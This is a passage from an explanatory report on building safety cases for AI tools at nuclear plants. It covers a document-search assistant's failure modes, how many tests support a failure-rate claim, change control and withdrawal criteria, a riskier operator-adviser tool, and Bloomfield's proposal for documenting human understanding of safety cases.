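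The licensee can address some of these defeaters with little effort. It could block the assistant from answering until the document comparison is complete, and always display tables in full. Adelard also advises designing the screen so that users can tell which information is more trustworthy. Here, the screen could label the list of pages as the AI's selection and the pages themselves as approved text.

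A crew could see all the right pages and still apply the wrong limit, so the case also needs a side-claim that trained staff can interpret the pages correctly. Their licences and requalification records would support this claim. Adelard warns that a plant may adopt AI partly to use less skilled and cheaper staff. If this licensee did so, the side-claim would lose that support.

The most serious defeater for the whole case is an omission by the assistant. Suppose one of the two cooling pumps fails while the emergency generator that would power the other is out for maintenance. The assistant shows the page that allows 72 hours to restore a failed pump but omits the page that requires the crew to treat the second pump as unavailable too and act within a few hours. The displayed page is current, accurate and relevant, so checking it against the controlled document would not reveal the omission.

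To answer this defeater, the licensee would have to test the assistant with questions about combined failures and count any missing page as an error. The procedure could also forbid staff from using the assistant to conclude that no other limit applies. The crew would still review all the equipment out of service in the usual way. Some chance of an omission would remain, and a named manager would have to accept this residual doubt or refuse the tool.

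### How many tests without a failure

The table's figure of 3,000 tests comes from a short calculation. If the assistant fails on a fraction p of questions, it passes one test with probability 1 − p. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The licensee wants a test that a tool with an unacceptable failure rate, p₀ or worse, would have at most a 5% chance of passing. That requires

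(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3 / p₀,

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀ when p₀ is small. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 tests. For 1 in 10,000, it is 29,956.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 questions is good enough depends on how often people use the assistant and how well they check its answers. At 40 questions a day, the assistant would fail about once every 25 days. If staff caught 90% of these failures, one or two a year would still get through. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would reduce this to about one every seven years, but the licensee would need ten times as many tests to support that claim.

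A good tool can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 questions. If the licensee corrects the tool after a failure, it can't count the other 2,999 results, because the corrected tool is a different one. It could instead decide beforehand to allow one failure, which would require about 4,740 tests, or two, which would require about 6,300.

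Published trials on nuclear documents have been far smaller and have included failures. In one, a system that searched NuScale's safety analysis report got 37 of 200 questions wrong.

**Unrepresentative questions.** The calculation applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 5,000 routine questions but on 1 in 50 that involve combined failures. If only 1% of the test questions are about combined failures, its overall failure rate in the test is

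(0.99 × 0.0002) + (0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0004,

and it has about a 30% chance of passing all 3,000. If such questions make up 20% of real use, perhaps because staff look up the simple limits from memory, the real failure rate is about 0.0042, or 1 in 240. That is four times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

The licensee could collect realistic test questions by running the assistant alongside existing working methods for several months. This would fit the finding from the ONR and Environment Agency sandbox that plants should introduce AI in phases. The two regulators also advise assuming that existing training data is no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation. The same caution applies to test questions, so a result from one reactor should not count as proof for another with different specifications.

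The tests must also be independent. If an engineer writes 300 questions and a language model rewords each one ten times, the licensee has 3,000 questions but perhaps only 300 separate tests. If the rewordings of each question always pass or fail together, a result with no failures supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

Engineers often test conventional software at its boundary values, because its behaviour between them is predictable. Adelard points out that AI systems can fail far from any obvious boundary, so a few well-chosen difficult questions can't replace a large sample.

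**Changed prompts and models.** The result also applies only to the version the licensee tested. Someone might add the instruction "show only the most relevant page" to tidy the display, and the assistant would then omit the second page in every combined failure. If ten versions each pass 300 tests, only the 300 tests of the latest version count as evidence for it.

An update to the model can cause more widespread changes. Adelard says that it is not feasible to predict how retraining will change a model's behaviour, and that even the order of the training data can affect the result. An update meant to improve searches for electrical equipment could worsen searches for pumps.

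### Controlling changes after approval

The upkeep sub-claim therefore needs as much attention as the original tests. Adelard expects a licensee to control every item that can affect an AI system's behaviour, including its training and test data. For the search assistant, the controlled version would consist of the language model, its instructions, the embedding model, the retrieval settings, the document store and the display software. A checksum can show whether any of these files has changed.

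Adelard says that any change to the inputs of the training process is likely to require complete revalidation. The plant may revise its documents every month, and reviewing 3,000 answers by hand at five minutes each would take 250 hours. The search assistant avoids most of this work because each test question has a known list of correct pages, so ordinary software can mark the results. Engineers would only have to update the list when a document changed. Software could not mark free text in this way, which is another reason to restrict the assistant to displaying pages.

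A fixed test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers adjust the assistant whenever it fails one of the 3,000 questions, it may eventually pass them all without getting better at new questions. The licensee should therefore keep some questions hidden from the developers and collect new ones from the logs.

The log should record each question, the pages shown, the software version and any error the user reported. If the licensee discovers that version 1.3 had a faulty index for nine days, it can find everyone who used that version during those days and check what they did with the results.

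*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking such records directly to the safety case. When a monitor raises an alarm or engineers change the system, software would reopen the affected claims. Engineers would then classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain and plan new evidence, considering its cost and importance to safety. The team illustrates the idea with a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. So far it has built only the part for the design stage, which updates the safety case when some of the mathematical checks change, and has yet to build the parts for monitoring and later changes.

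The licensee should write the withdrawal criteria before staff start using the assistant, when nobody yet depends on it. It might suspend the assistant if:

- a wrong or missing page contributes to an action on the plant;
- the installed files differ from the approved version;
- the document comparison fails;
- an audit finds three or more failures in 500 logged questions.

The threshold for suspension, three failures in an audit of 500 questions, also comes from a calculation. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an audit would find 0.5 failures on average, and the chance of finding three or more is only about 1.4%. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, that chance would be about 88%. But a smaller rise, to 1 in 250, would trigger suspension in only about a third of audits, so the licensee should also add up the results over several audits of the same version.

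Suspending use of the model has to be easy, or managers will be reluctant to order it. Staff must still be able to find limits in the controlled documents at any hour without the model, so the plant has to keep those documents accessible and keep staff in practice at using them.

### What changes for an operator adviser

Suppose the licensee wants a language model that reads live plant data during a disturbance and recommends which cooling pump to start, but can't operate the pumps itself. The licensee could try to reuse the structure of the search assistant's safety case, but most of the sub-claims would lose support.

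| Sub-claim | What happens to its evidence |
|---|---|
| **Documents** | Partly lost. The licensee can still control the procedures, but the adviser also depends on sensor readings, which may be wrong but plausible. |
| **Copying** | Lost. The recommendation is new text, so there is no approved page to compare it with. |
| **Retrieval**, now "the recommendation is correct" | Lost. The right pump depends on the condition of the whole plant, and experts may have to judge each answer. |
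| **People** | Seriously weakened. The crew has little time, and no published experiment measures how well licensed operators catch a model's errors. |
| **Upkeep** | Partly lost. Version control works as before, but repeating the tests costs far more. |

Testing the model on 3,000 simulated disturbances would take 1,500 hours on a simulator with a crew if each took half an hour. The licensee could run the simulations faster without a crew, but that would provide no evidence about how people respond to bad advice. Real disturbances are also rare, so nobody knows how common each kind is well enough to choose a representative sample.

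Under the propagation rule, any unsupported sub-claim leaves the top claim unsupported too. The licensee can't make up for missing evidence on recommendations with excellent version control. It also can't accept all the gaps as residual doubts, because together they mean it doesn't know how often the adviser is wrong or whether anyone would notice.

The licensee could instead change the system by adding ordinary software that blocks any recommendation to start a pump that the plant's records list as unavailable. Engineers can verify this rule by conventional methods because it has a yes-or-no answer. The software would not detect a pump failure that nobody had recorded. A simulator could also test the recommendation first, but it would start from the same sensor readings as the language model, so an error in those readings could affect both.

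A tighter restriction would have the model find and display the relevant procedure without recommending a pump. The tool would then be close to the search assistant, so much of the original evidence would apply again. The licensee would still have to show that staff could use it during a disturbance without being distracted.

The licensee's remaining option is to argue that the adviser removes more risk than it adds. This would require trials in which crews with the adviser made fewer serious mistakes than crews without it, including when the advice was wrong. None of the experiments on operator advice described earlier made that comparison.

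### Showing that people understand the case

A licensee could assemble all this evidence without anyone on its staff understanding it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that the original purpose of a safety case is to demonstrate and communicate understanding. He generalises from an Office for Nuclear Regulation principle that decision makers should understand the relevant risks well enough to make valid decisions and take responsibility for them. Guerra and Khlaaf, whose report Bloomfield cites, object to AI drafting on similar grounds, but he also proposes how people could make their understanding explicit and open to challenge.

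Bloomfield bases his definition of understanding on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For Elgin, people understand a subject when they can use an account of it to explain, reason and act, not merely repeat it. The parts of the account must support one another, and evidence must connect it to reality. The account may contain simplifications that are "true enough" for the purpose. For example, an engineer might treat a pump as either working or failed, as long as they know when a partly working pump would matter.

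People often believe they understand a system until they have to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Bloomfield also warns of "epistemic debt", in which people use automation to produce work they don't understand well enough to correct or maintain. He takes that idea from research on programming, so its application to safety cases is still a hypothesis.

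He proposes two documents. One, an Understanding Basis, is a structured argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. For the search assistant, it might explain why the test questions resemble real ones, which simplifications the failure calculation makes, what doubts remain, and what discovery would reverse the decision.

In a Personal Understanding Statement, one participant in the decision sets out what they understand, with evidence, and why this is sufficient for their role. For example, the manager who approves the assistant might have to explain how a missing page could mislead a crew and why the remaining risk is acceptable; saying only that they had reviewed the test report would not be enough.

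The Understanding Basis would include "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and questions that make a reviewer examine the reasoning. Bloomfield suggests that an assessor could test whether reviewers understand an argument by giving them a plausible one with a logical flaw, having them retell a formal argument in ordinary language, or seeing whether they can defend it without automated help.

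Bloomfield's team developed software, in a DARPA project called Clarissa, that assembles safety cases from reusable patterns of argument, or "theories". But he lists several defeaters for the claim that such tools help. A language model's errors may be hard to see, suitable theories may not exist, and a theory may be as hard to check as the case built from it. Reviewers who receive a finished case may discuss and challenge it less, and the case may be internally consistent but no longer match the real plant.

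The two documents are only a proposal. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary and reports no trial results. He has not yet settled how an Understanding Basis would relate to an ordinary safety case, and he plans trials to examine the benefits and burdens. He is also not an independent judge of the method, since he co-wrote *Assurance 2.0* and worked on an earlier Adelard report for ONR.

Personal Understanding Statements could take considerable time. Suppose an evaluation takes 40 hours to write by hand and a drafting tool saves half of that. If the author and the reviewer each spend four hours on a statement and half an hour answering questions about it, they use nine of the 20 hours saved. For a routine screening that takes two hours, the statements would take longer than the work. A licensee could reasonably require them only for important decisions, such as approving a new AI tool or changing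 safety equipment.

The statements could also become more paperwork. An engineer could ask a language model to write a convincing one, which would defeat its purpose. Questioning people in person, without letting them consult the model or the text, would make this harder. To test whether the effort is worthwhile, researchers could plant errors in a draft and have some reviewers prepare statements and answer questions while others spend the same number of hours rereading it. They could then compare which group finds more of the errors.
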